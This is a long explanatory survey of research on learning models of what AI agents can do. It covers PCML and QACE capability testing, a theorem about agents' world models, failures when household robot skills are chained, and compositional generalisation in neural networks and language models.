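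A later program, QACE, handles capabilities whose effects are random. It receives the names of an agent's capabilities and learns their preconditions, their possible effects and the probability of each effect. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged and it is at the item's location. When the robot tries under these conditions, it gets the item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and changes nothing 10% of the time.

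QACE learns lifted models. It learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and when the researchers tested the models on problems with more objects, the error was close to zero for all five agents, which included the café robot, a warehouse robot and a lift controller. But all five agents ran on planning software, so a small lifted model of each probably existed, as it did in the package world of Bonet and Geffner.

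### How PCML tests an agent

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, applied the approach to agents run by neural networks. Their program, PCML, needs an *abstraction function*, which turns an exact simulator state into a list of the facts that hold in it. A person has to supply the predicates for PCML, whereas SkillWrapper invents its own. One test environment is a 7×7 grid with locked doors, a key and several lava tiles. There, the abstraction function records only the agent's quadrant and the key's quadrant, so about a dozen cells count as the same place.

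In PCML, a capability consists of an aim and a set of rules. The aim is a single fact for the agent to bring about, such as holding the blue key. Each rule has a condition and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An outcome includes every recorded fact that changed, whether or not the change was part of the aim. PCML finds the aims by taking a random walk through the simulator and noting which facts change. It then adds the same changes for other objects of the same type, in case the agent can bring those about too.

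PCML builds two models from the record of the agent's attempts. The *pessimistic* model allows only results the agent has already produced, while the *optimistic* model allows every result the record doesn't rule out. Suppose the agent has fetched the blue key from the north-west quadrant, has failed from the south-west, and has never tried from the two eastern quadrants. According to the pessimistic model, it can fetch the key only from the north-west. The optimistic model also allows success from the north-east and south-east. Any model that accounts for the whole record lies between these two, so the testers still have to find out what the agent can do where the two disagree.

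PCML searches for a test on which the two models disagree strongly. It follows the predictions of both through a series of up to 20 capabilities. One version of the program compares the resulting probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, by their total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

where the sum runs over all states *s*. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no state is possible under both. If one model gives the agent an 80% chance of ending up with the key, the other gives it no chance, and they agree about everything else, the distance is 0.8.

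There are too many possible series to compare them all, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It briefly explores many ways to begin a series and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The agent then carries out the chosen test 25 times, and PCML updates both models. In a second version, PCML-S, the search follows individual sampled states, and only those that both models allow. It doesn't need to look past a state that only one model allows, because if the agent lands there, the other model is already wrong.

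Testing whole sequences of capabilities matters because some situations arise only after particular earlier steps. In an emergency-response simulation, the agent could reach several transitions only through specific sequences. PCML found these sequences consistently, but random testing did not.

### What the convergence theorems require

Bramblett and colleagues prove that PCML eventually finds the right model if the agent's true model can be expressed in the given predicates and objects. A finite set of observations is then enough to make the pessimistic and optimistic models agree. Once they agree and the observations include every possible outcome of every capability in every state, both match the true model. With unlimited samples, the estimated probabilities also converge to the true ones.

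A model is expressible only if the chance of each outcome depends solely on facts that the predicates can represent. This condition combines the assumptions of sufficient preconditions, complete effects and independence from context. The theorems therefore assume most of what one would want to find out about a neural agent.

The condition can fail in the quadrant example. Suppose the agent always gets the key from the western half of a quadrant but only 60% of the time from the eastern half. A tester who starts it equally often in each half measures a success rate of 80%. If an earlier capability always leaves the agent in the eastern half, the success rate after that capability is 60%. More samples won't correct the 80% forecast because, as with the bad grip, the abstraction function gives both cases the same description.

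Seeing every outcome in every state is also demanding, since twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million states. The pessimistic model, which PCML returns as its result, is little help with untested states because, by the paper's first theorem, it allows exactly the recorded transitions. In this respect it resembles the year-long diary, but it can still predict new sequences by chaining recorded transitions. Even a small table of transitions yields far more sequences than anyone could test, so these are real predictions, provided that expressibility holds.

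### What the tests found

The agents included GPT-4.1-mini in the grid and a simulated SayCan robot with four blocks and a cup on a tabletop. In SayCan, a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B, chooses among ready-made skills such as picking up a block and placing it somewhere. The researchers also tested several planning programs and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to cook in the game *Overcooked*. The table lists some of the capabilities that PCML found.

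| Agent | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Go to the north-west quadrant | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door without needing to |
| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Get the blue key, which is in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan robot with Llama-3.1-8B | Put the green block on the yellow block | Succeeds about 6% of the time; lifts the whole tower 40% of the time; also unstacks blocks or knocks them down |
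| LAO*, a planning program | Place block A | Puts it on C if C is clear, and otherwise on B |

The result for the key is the opposite of what most people would expect. A tester who starts the agent only next to the key might see it fail and conclude that it cannot pick up keys, while one who starts it only in the north-west might conclude that it usually can. The conditional rules show this difference, which an overall success rate would hide.

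The rules also record what the agent does when it fails, which matters for longer tasks. A robot that leaves the green block where it is can try again, but one that lifts the whole tower may have undone several earlier steps. Bramblett and colleagues attribute many of the SayCan robot's errors to its object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. A planner using a model of only the robot's moves would still expect the stacking to work, even if the model were entirely correct about what happens when the gripper closes on a block.

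LAO* shows a different gap between moves and capabilities. The rules allow it to put block A on B even when C is clear, but it never does, because of how it breaks ties between equally good choices. A capability model therefore records this preference the same way it would record an inability. LAO* might put A on B without trouble if asked specifically to do so. Bramblett and colleagues regard distinguishing preferences from real constraints as an open problem.

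PCML's accuracy was compared with that of random testing, in which the agent carries out random series of 30 capabilities. PCML-S had about 60% less error than random testing in the grid and about 20% less for the SayCan robot. The robot's behaviour varies so much from one attempt to the next that a well-chosen test reveals less. In a world of stacked blocks, random testing needed 19 times as many executions to reach PCML's accuracy. These results show that choosing tests by disagreement is efficient, but not that the finished models are accurate enough to plan with, since a model with 60% less error than a poor one could still be too inaccurate.

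### Capabilities that are "not liftable"

All of these models are grounded, with separate entries for each named object. Bramblett and colleagues also developed algorithms to lift the models, but the lifted versions predicted poorly, and they concluded that the capabilities were "not liftable". The grid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not from others, even though the quadrants had the same connections to their neighbours. The quadrants are the objects in this case, so the assumption of uniformity across objects fails.

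This brief remark may be the paper's most important finding for anyone who wants a small model. Without lifting, a tester has to try every ordered pair of blocks, which means 12 pairs for four blocks and 380 for 20. Skipping some on the assumption that all pairs are alike would be unsafe, because a detector that confuses yellow with green may have no trouble with red and blue. The 6% success rate for green on yellow is therefore little evidence about other pairs.

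A missing predicate could produce the same failure. Two quadrants with the same connections can differ in other ways, for instance if one has lava beside the path, and a lifted description might fit if it had a predicate for lava. Alternatively, the language model may handle some parts of the grid badly regardless of what is in them, perhaps because of how positions appear in its prompt. Mirroring the grid from left to right would help distinguish the two explanations. If the failures moved with the lava, better predicates could make the lifted model fit. If they stayed in the same corner, the lifted model would need a predicate for each corner, which would make it effectively grounded.

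QACE's lifted models, by contrast, had almost no error on problems with more objects than the ones QACE learned from. The two programs come from the same group and test agents in similar ways, so the difference is probably due mostly to QACE's agents, which all ran on planning software.

### Limits of the tests

PCML's error measure covers only single transitions. The researchers ran the agent through a thousand episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities, recorded how often each result followed each capability in each state, and averaged the differences between these frequencies and the model's. Small single-step errors can grow over a long task. If each step works 85% of the time and the model puts it at 90%, the error per step is only 5 percentage points. Over ten steps, assuming the steps are independent, the model predicts success 35% of the time, while the true figure is 20%. The measure may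 also miss an error in the abstraction, like the one with the two halves of a quadrant, if the evaluation averages over the same mixture of starting positions as the tests.

The score also mainly covers errors in situations where the agent has some chance of success. Before the evaluation, Bramblett and colleagues removed rules under which the agent never achieved its aim, and discarded capabilities it had never achieved at all. A user may care just as much about correctly predicting failure.

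Each aim in PCML is a single fact, so it models "get the key" and "go to the north-west" but not a request for both at once. A planner can chain the two capabilities, but the language model may behave differently if someone puts both aims in one instruction, and the learned rules do not predict how.

The method also needs a simulator that reveals every relevant fact and lets the tester return the agent to the same starting state for repeated runs. A program that sends e-mails or moves money can't be reset this way unless someone builds a realistic copy of its surroundings. On a physical robot, the facts would have to come from cameras, and SkillWrapper's trouble with the sponge shows that a single misread fact can spoil a plan.

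GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were small models even when the paper appeared. Current agents would probably do much better on the same tasks, which could make them easier to model. If an agent gets the key every time from every quadrant, the quadrants no longer differ and a lifted description fits. On harder tasks, though, the differences between objects may return. The results therefore show that the capabilities of some neural agents are hard to describe in lifted form, but this may not be true of stronger agents.

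Work on other language-model agents has so far tested different things. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which one language model invents tasks for another and judges the answers. It found surprising abilities and failures in GPT and Llama models, but each task was a single question and answer in text. The system lists abilities without the preconditions and effects needed to predict what happens when they are used in sequence.

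*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) comes closer to an action model. Its program sorts the steps of an agent's runs into a small number of states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and counts how often each state follows each other state. From these counts it computes the chance that the agent succeeds within any given number of steps. The program also directly tests one part of independence from context by checking whether the next state depends only on the present one or also on the one before it. The researchers fitted the model to half of the runs from seven simulated agent systems and checked it on the other half. The predicted and actual chances of success never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the method can recover a simple chain of states where one exists. The researchers did not test whether real agents behave like such a chain, and left real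 runs on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and τ-bench, a test of customer service with tools, for future work.

### A theorem about what competent agents know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from the actions it chooses for different goals, without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained. This may seem to remove the need to test each capability.

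The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of the transitions never change. Write P for the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. It is then possible to estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

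√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.10 for goals of depth 101 and at most about 0.03 for goals of depth 1,001. The error can therefore be small even when the agent's performance is mediocre, if the goals are long enough.

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a worn lock might open with an unknown probability each time the agent tries it. For a given *k*, the agent can aim for the lock to open at most *k* times in 100 attempts or more than *k* times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If the lock opens 70% of the time, an optimal agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, so the point at which it switches reveals the probability. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely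 goal only when that goal is at least half as likely as the other. Here that happens only for *k* from 68 to 71, so the agent's choices still reveal the probability to within about two percentage points.

The result depends on goals made up of sequential sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The main theorem covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses partially observable ones.

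The procedure recovers a model of how the environment responds to primitive actions. In the grid game, the model would include that an agent standing in the right place can pick up the key. It would not include that GPT-4.1-mini fails when it starts near the key, because that failure comes from the agent's choices. The procedure recovers roughly the same model from two agents with very different weaknesses if both are competent enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know how its environment works and still fail because it plans badly.

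The theorem accounts for the agent's limits only through δ, whose value it assumes. If we knew that δ was at most 0.2 for all goals of a certain depth, we could use the recovered model to forecast how well the agent would do on them. For example, if we computed that the best possible agent achieves one of these goals 90% of the time, we could conclude that this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time. But to establish δ, we would have to know how well the agent does on composite goals, which is what we wanted to forecast. We also cannot establish δ on a few goals and extend it to the rest. The proof uses only *n* composite goals, so an agent could do well on those, reveal an accurate model of its environment and fail at everything else.

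Richens and colleagues found something similar when they trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, no matter how much training they received, so the theorem's error bound did not apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A planner could use these probabilities to work out how to achieve the goals the agents failed at, but the probabilities would not show which goals those were.

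## Household robot skills that work alone and fail in sequence

Unlike SkillWrapper's robot arm, many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA learns from demonstrations, and exactly where it leaves the robot and the objects varies between attempts. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured how much this variation matters by running the same trained skills from tidy starting states and from the states the robot's earlier skills had left behind.

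### The same skills from two kinds of starting state

The tests took place in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities such as making popcorn and putting shoes on a rack. Rui and colleagues took existing recordings of human operators doing these activities by remote control, cut them into segments that each cover one skill, and used the segments to train several versions of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. One version handles navigation, another grasping, another doors, and so on.

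To test each skill in isolation, the researchers reset the simulator to the moment an operator had begun that skill and let the robot try it from there.

| Skill | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 | 97% |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 | 67% |
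| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 | 88% |

In the full runs, an AI agent divided each task into skills and started them one at a time. Every 200 simulator steps, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged from head and wrist camera images whether the current skill had succeeded. If it had, the agent started the next one. Otherwise the robot continued until the skill's time limit, after which the agent could retry or change the plan. The networks and task set-ups were the same as in the isolated tests, so the main difference was the state in which each skill began.

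The robot attempted ten tasks three times each and completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the benchmark's reference plans. It completed half of the four-step plan for turning on a radio and 46% of the eight-step plan for popcorn, but only 6% of the 26-step plan for freezing pies and none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs. It almost never finished a whole task. In the round of ten runs that Rui and colleagues analysed in detail, it finished only the radio task.

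The isolated rates suggest something much better. Take the four steps of fetching an object and putting it in a container: move, pick up, move, place in. The product estimate is

0.771 × 0.966 × 0.771 × 0.846 ≈ 49%.

This figure is only an illustration, since Rui and colleagues did not calculate it or test those four steps as a separate task. A chore that repeats the four steps three times has 12 steps. If each step succeeded as often as it did when tested alone, and the run ended at the first failure, the robot would complete about 37% of the steps on average. On the three of the ten tasks with 12-step reference plans, the robot averaged 22%, 8% and 0%, even though the agent could retry failed skills.

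### Finished but not ready

Each skill has a postcondition, a fact that must hold for the skill to count as complete. Rui and colleagues argue that a skill can meet its postcondition and still leave a state that the next skill cannot use. For example, the robot moves towards a can until the can is in view, which may satisfy "the robot has gone to the can". If the can is still on the far side of the room, the arm can't reach it and the pick-up fails. Similarly, the robot can open a door as instructed but end up facing away from the object it needs next.

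In these failures, the first skill succeeds but leaves the robot in a state outside the next skill's initiation set, because the recordings that trained the next skill began where a human operator had left the robot. This differs from the familiar problem of small errors building up while a robot carries out one movement.

The remedy that Rui and colleagues propose is to check two things before moving on: that the current skill has met its postcondition, φ, and that the state is ready for the next skill, ρ. The agent advances only if φ ∧ ρ holds, where ∧ means "and". The readiness check comes from a template for the next skill:

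| Next skill | What must hold first |
|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is visible and the gripper can reach it |
| Open door *a* | the handle or edge of *a* is visible and within reach |
| Place *x* in *c* | the robot holds *x*, *c* is within reach and its opening looks usable |

These nine templates, one for each skill, are lifted STRIPS preconditions. Together they would cover all 81 ordered pairs of skills. If they were sufficient, the robot's skills would have the small lifted model that planners need.

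Rui and colleagues have not yet tested the templates, but they did test one part of the idea. In one set of ten runs, the judge accepted a navigation step once the robot had reached the right area. In another set with the same tasks and networks, the target also had to be within arm's reach. The stricter rule exposed 35 readiness failures instead of 23 and led to 99 navigation attempts instead of 74. The robot also turned on the radio, which it had failed to do under the looser rule, but with only one run per task, this could be luck.

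The stricter check mostly detected failures without fixing them. When it found that the robot was too far from the can, the navigation skill still had to move the robot closer, and it often ran out of time.

The other causes of failure are harder to fit into a template. Under the stricter rule, Rui and colleagues classified 130 failed attempts. In 35, navigation stopped short of the target, and in 37 the target was out of view or the robot went for the wrong object. The remaining 58 were failures of control: 31 grasps that did not close or hold, 15 handles, switches or buttons that did not move, and 12 misplaced objects. In most of these 58 cases the robot had got to the object, so the attempt would probably have met the preconditions of a template that requires only visibility and reach. Yet the pick-up skill had failed only once in 29 isolated tests. Perhaps the angle of approach matters,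 or how far an earlier attempt had pushed the object. Until someone identifies the relevant facts, the model lacks the predicates to predict these failures.

### How much of the gap comes from the handover

The samples for skills tested alone are small. Placing on a surface succeeded in all six trials, but a skill that works only 61% of the time would do the same in about one set of six trials out of twenty, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the skill is reliable.

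The success criteria also differ. In the isolated tests, a vision-language model judged each attempt and people reviewed its decisions. In the full runs, the simulator's logical test determined whether the robot had finished the task, while one person scored progress from video and gave no credit for valid plans that departed from the reference. The vision-language model also supplied the causes of failure. Two of the researchers judged a sample of the attempts without seeing its verdicts and confirmed 20 of 21 failures, but they did not check the causes.

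Comparing single attempts avoids some of these differences, because the same model judged them in both settings. In the isolated tests, 90 of 104 attempts (87%) succeeded. In the detailed round of full runs, 100 of 232 (43%) did. The 43% figure somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the agent retries failed steps, so a step that cannot succeed can add several failures. The mix of skills also differed between the two settings.

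A more serious doubt is whether the isolated rates are typical. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also restored BEHAVIOR-1K to the start of individual skills, but it covered all 50 tasks in the demonstration set and used programmed tests of success instead of a model's judgement. With skill instructions, π0.5 completed only 48.4% of the skills. This was a single network for 34 kinds of skill, so the figure doesn't contradict the higher rates for Rui and colleagues' specialised networks, but it does show how much a rate depends on which skills and objects are tested. When Ma and colleagues trained π0.5 on a smaller set of 12 tasks and instructed it only with the overall task, it opened doors 78% of the time while cooking hot dogs and 9% of the time while making microwave popcorn. Seven successes out of seven are therefore weak evidence about the next door, and a single lifted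 operator for opening doors would be badly wrong for some doors.

If the true success rate per skill is close to one half, four steps in a row succeed about 5% of the time, so failed tasks need no special explanation. Ma and colleagues report that π0.5 completed 69% of the skills for cooking hot dogs in isolation but scored zero on the full task. Multiplying the rates for individual skills already predicts almost certain failure, because the reference plan used by Rui and colleagues for this task has 13 steps, and 13 rates that average 69% have a product of at most 0.8%. The zero score therefore need not reflect a handover problem. Detecting one requires comparing how often individual steps succeed in isolation and in sequence, because success on a long task will be near zero either way.

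### Training skills to end in a useful state

Robotics researchers knew about handover failures well before VLAs. An obvious remedy, training each skill on the states that the previous skill leaves behind, gets harder along the chain. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) explains that a skill that handles more varied starting states tends to produce more varied end states, all of which the next skill must then handle. In a simulated chair assembly with four steps, a robot trained this way learned the first three steps but never the last.

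Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each skill to end where the next one can begin. They first trained the skills separately and then adjusted them together, with the help of an extra network for each handover. This network learns to give scores near 1 to states from which the next skill has succeeded and scores near 0 to states in which the current skill tends to stop. When skill *i* completes its step in state *s*, it earns an additional reward of

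Dᵢ₊₁(s),

the score of that end state as a start for skill *i* + 1. A robot that attaches a chair leg but knocks the other parts across the table now earns less than one that keeps the parts in place. Success on the whole chair rose from 0% to 56%, and on a table with four legs from 59% to 87%. The arm returned to a fixed pose after every step, which removed one source of variation.

This training makes learned skills more like the subgoal options of Konidaris and colleagues. But Lee and colleagues always ran the steps in the same order, so each skill's end states had to suit only one next skill. A grip that works well for attaching a leg may not suit handing the leg to someone. A robot that combines its skills freely would need each skill to end in states that suit every possible next skill, or it would need several versions of each skill.

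An end state that suits the next skill can also cause trouble further along. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot*, give the example of a robot that picks up a block with one arm, passes it to the other and puts it on a peg. A slight change in how the first arm holds the block can make the later steps harder. Their system leaves the trained skills unchanged, but each skill accepts a target for where it should end. A separate policy chooses the targets by estimating

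V(s) = the probability of completing the whole task from state *s*.

The skills remain reusable, while the policy that chooses the targets has to learn each long task anew.

Another approach is to accept that some handovers will fail and train the robot to recover. In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot hand-written controllers for picking and placing, recorded the states in which the controllers failed, and trained a recovery policy to start from those states. The policy can make small movements or hand control back to any of the original controllers, and it earns a reward only if the robot then finishes the task. The success rate rose from 70% to 90% for moving a piece of bread between bins, from 51% to 83% for putting a box on a shelf, and from 38% to 57% when the shelf was cluttered.

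Recovery plays the same role as regrasping in the example of the key and the door. The placing controller's designers meant the robot to start it outside the shelf with the box upright. The recovery policy learned to move a tilted box inside the shelf first, so that the controller straightened it by pushing it against the back wall. The designers had not foreseen this use, and a precondition based on their intentions would have ruled it out. However, the method needs a good simulator and controllers that already work reliably from some states.

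Reward-based methods did not transfer easily to VLAs, which learn mostly from fixed sets of recordings. *Long-VLA* (2025) describes a way to reduce handover failures without rewards. The network relies on a camera that overlooks the scene while the robot approaches an object, then switches to the camera on the gripper when the robot begins to handle it. Changes that earlier steps made elsewhere in the room then affect the network's input less during the delicate part. In a real eight-step sorting task, the average number of steps completed in a row rose from 2.3 to 5.5.

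More recently, researchers have returned to training with rewards. In *π_RL* (2025), π0.5 practised sequences of five tasks in simulation with no reset between them, so it learned from the states it had left behind. The share of sequences it completed rose from 61.3% to 87.0%. Rui and colleagues also call for household skills to be trained on data from the states that earlier skills leave, because they expect that more recordings from clean starting states would not fully close the gap.

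### Robots that follow five instructions in a row

The five-task sequences come from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm at a table pushes and stacks blocks, opens a drawer, moves a slider and switches lights. In the usual version, the network is trained in three environments and tested in a fourth. *MAPS* (2025) explains that the robot receives each new instruction only after completing the previous one. An automatic check detects completion, and *RoVer* (2025) gives a limit of 360 control steps per task.

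The results are quite different from those on BEHAVIOR-1K. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which a robot completed at least one, two, three, four or five tasks in a row. The last column is the first rate raised to the fifth power, which is the five-task rate one would expect if every task were as likely to succeed as the first. The figures for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, come from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Those for MDT, an older policy, come from *Long-VLA*, and those for a baseline trained only by imitation come from *CounterAlign* (2026).

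| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Forecast for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 77.5 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 96.3 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 79.7 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
| MDT | 93.3 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 70.7 |
| Imitation baseline | 90.6 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 61.0 |

For π0.5, the powers of 0.935 predict the success rates to within two percentage points over all five steps, with no sign that handovers do any harm. GR00T-N1.6 starts with a higher success rate than π0.5 but ends with a lower one, 11 points below its forecast. Of the sequences in which it completed four tasks, it completed the fifth in only 90%. MDT ends almost 20 points below its forecast, while the imitation baseline does better than forecast.

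The last of these results suggests caution about the first. Some sequences are easier than others, and the robots that reach the fifth task are mostly on the easy ones. As in the example of the bright and dim rooms, this makes later success more likely than the product suggests, while bad handovers make it less likely. The two effects can cancel out, so the close match for π0.5 does not prove that its steps are independent. *Long-VLA* reports a direct test on CALVIN in which a policy did worse on tasks in a continuous sequence than on the same tasks started separately from familiar states. The success rate on the first task is also an average over whichever tasks came first, so it can be used to predict average performance but not to tell an easy sequence from a hard one.

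Still, no policy in the table loses nearly as much as the household robot did. Length explains part of the difference, since the BEHAVIOR-1K plans average about 12 steps. But a robot with a 93.5% chance of success at each step would finish 12 steps 45% of the time.

The training data probably matter more. CALVIN has about 24 hours of "play" data, in which the robot does one thing after another without a fixed task. A recording of the arm opening the drawer may therefore begin with blocks scattered anywhere and the arm wherever it last stopped, much as in the test. *CounterAlign* reports about 41,800 time steps for each of 34 tasks, with more varied states than in LIBERO, another common benchmark. The household recordings also show whole tasks, but each skill in them starts from the result of a competent operator's previous step.

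The household robot also has to drive around, while CALVIN's arm stays at its table with everything close by. Of the household robot's 130 classified failures, 72 were cases of stopping short of the target, losing sight of it or choosing the wrong object. Household steps also depend more on one another. The robot cannot put a shoe on the rack unless it is holding the shoe, whereas CALVIN's arm can usually switch on a light wherever it left the blocks.

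A third benchmark helps separate these explanations. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on single instructions and short demonstrations with blocks, covers and buttons, then tested it on sequences of 6 to 18 steps. Like the robot in CALVIN, this one did not have to drive around, but it had not trained on long sequences. When an outside agent gave it one step at a time, it completed 76.0% of the steps it attempted, compared with 85.0% in isolation. An improved version, which also received recent camera images and the locations of the relevant objects, completed 86.7% in sequence and 95.2% in isolation.

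Both versions lost about nine percentage points per step. At their isolated success rates, the first would have completed about 4.7 steps in a row and the second about 8.6, but they completed 3.60 and 7.35. Giving the agent the simulator's exact signal for when a step was complete raised the second figure only to 7.37, so the agent's timing did not cause the shortfall. When π0.5 worked without the agent and received the whole list of steps in one instruction, it averaged 0.93 steps, mainly because it failed to work out which step to do next.

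For robots that stay in one place, the product estimate is moderately too high when training has not covered the states that earlier skills leave behind. The much larger loss in the household tests probably has a lot to do with driving, since each move changes what the robot can see and reach.

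## Language models asked to combine skills they already have

In the household tests, much of the trouble came from the position in which one skill left the robot for the next. Text puzzles remove that source of failure, so it is easier to see whether a trained network can recombine what it knows. For example, when a language model reverses a word and then doubles every letter, no physical position carries over from the first step to the second. The puzzles therefore test two of the four assumptions quite directly: independence from context and uniformity across objects, where the objects are words, numbers or functions.

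Puzzles hardly test the assumption of complete effects. A wrong step in a puzzle breaks nothing and uses nothing up, so its only possible side effect is on the text that the model reads next. A high score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence about agents that send messages or delete files, since one mistake by such an agent can rule out every later step.

### New commands made of familiar words

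The best-known test of this kind is older than today's language models. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct output for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

A few rules cover all the commands. The translation of "*x* twice" is the translation of *x* written two times, whatever *x* is. The translation of "*x* and *y*" is the translation of *x* followed by that of *y*. These rules form a small lifted model. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which were then the usual choice for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They split the commands in several ways, and the table shows the best network's score for each split.

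| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

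A network that had seen only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right, so it had not simply memorised them. Yet a network that could carry out "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice" failed on "jump twice". Networks did better with "turn left" because its action is also part of commands such as "walk left", so they had seen that action in many positions.

Even there, the errors followed no sensible rule. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A small symbolic model would need an exception for the second command, even though that command is simpler.

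Lake and Baroni also added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network therefore improved gradually on a new verb, and needed dozens of examples to handle it roughly like the others.

One remedy they proposed was to train a network on many small learning problems with similar rules. In 2023 they tried this with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Every training episode gave the words new meanings and showed a few examples of their use, so the network could do well only by learning how to use unfamiliar words. It then made almost no errors on the "jump" split, but it still failed on the length split.

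### Whether scale is enough

Language models have since grown much larger, and their training data contain far more combinations than SCAN does. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied whether size alone enables networks to generalize to new combinations. Each of their artificial tasks combined a few modules from a fixed set, much as a SCAN command combines verbs with words like "twice". They trained ordinary feedforward networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

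Generalisation improved with the size of the network and with the number of combinations in training. The number of combinations a network needed to train on grew more slowly than the total number of possible combinations. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate such a family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, rather than to the far larger number of combinations. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution.

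The coverage of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. The networks generalised badly when one group of modules never appeared together with the others in training. Redhardt and colleagues show that several sets of modules can then fit the training data equally well but give different results for the missing combinations, much as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds observed so far. SCAN had the same gap, because "jump" never appeared with another word in training. The networks also generalised worse when some modules appeared only rarely.

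Nobody knows the full list of a real language model's modules or which combinations of them its training data cover. Redhardt and colleagues regard finding suitable training data outside artificial tasks as an open problem. Their results explain why large models often recombine skills well, but therefore can't be used to predict which combinations will fail.

Looking inside the network may help with that. In the networks that generalised, a linear formula applied to the internal activity identified which modules a task used. The same measurement worked to some extent on image generators given prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Across groups of prompts, it accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in four generators' success rates.

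### Knowing both parts of a question

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the *compositionality gap*, a measure of recombination in language models. They asked questions with two parts, such as who won a certain golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born, and also asked each part separately. The gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both parts right.

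The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models and did not shrink as the models grew. It would be zero if knowing the parts were enough. Having the model write out and answer the intermediate question before answering the full question narrowed the gap. Current models write out such steps by default, so the 40% figure no longer describes them. Later work studies combinations that remain difficult even with written reasoning.

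In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the models had to learn both the skills and their combination from examples in the prompt. Each skill had an arbitrary symbol, so that the models could not have met the notation in training. In this example, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words":

| Task | Input | Output |
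|---|---|---|
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

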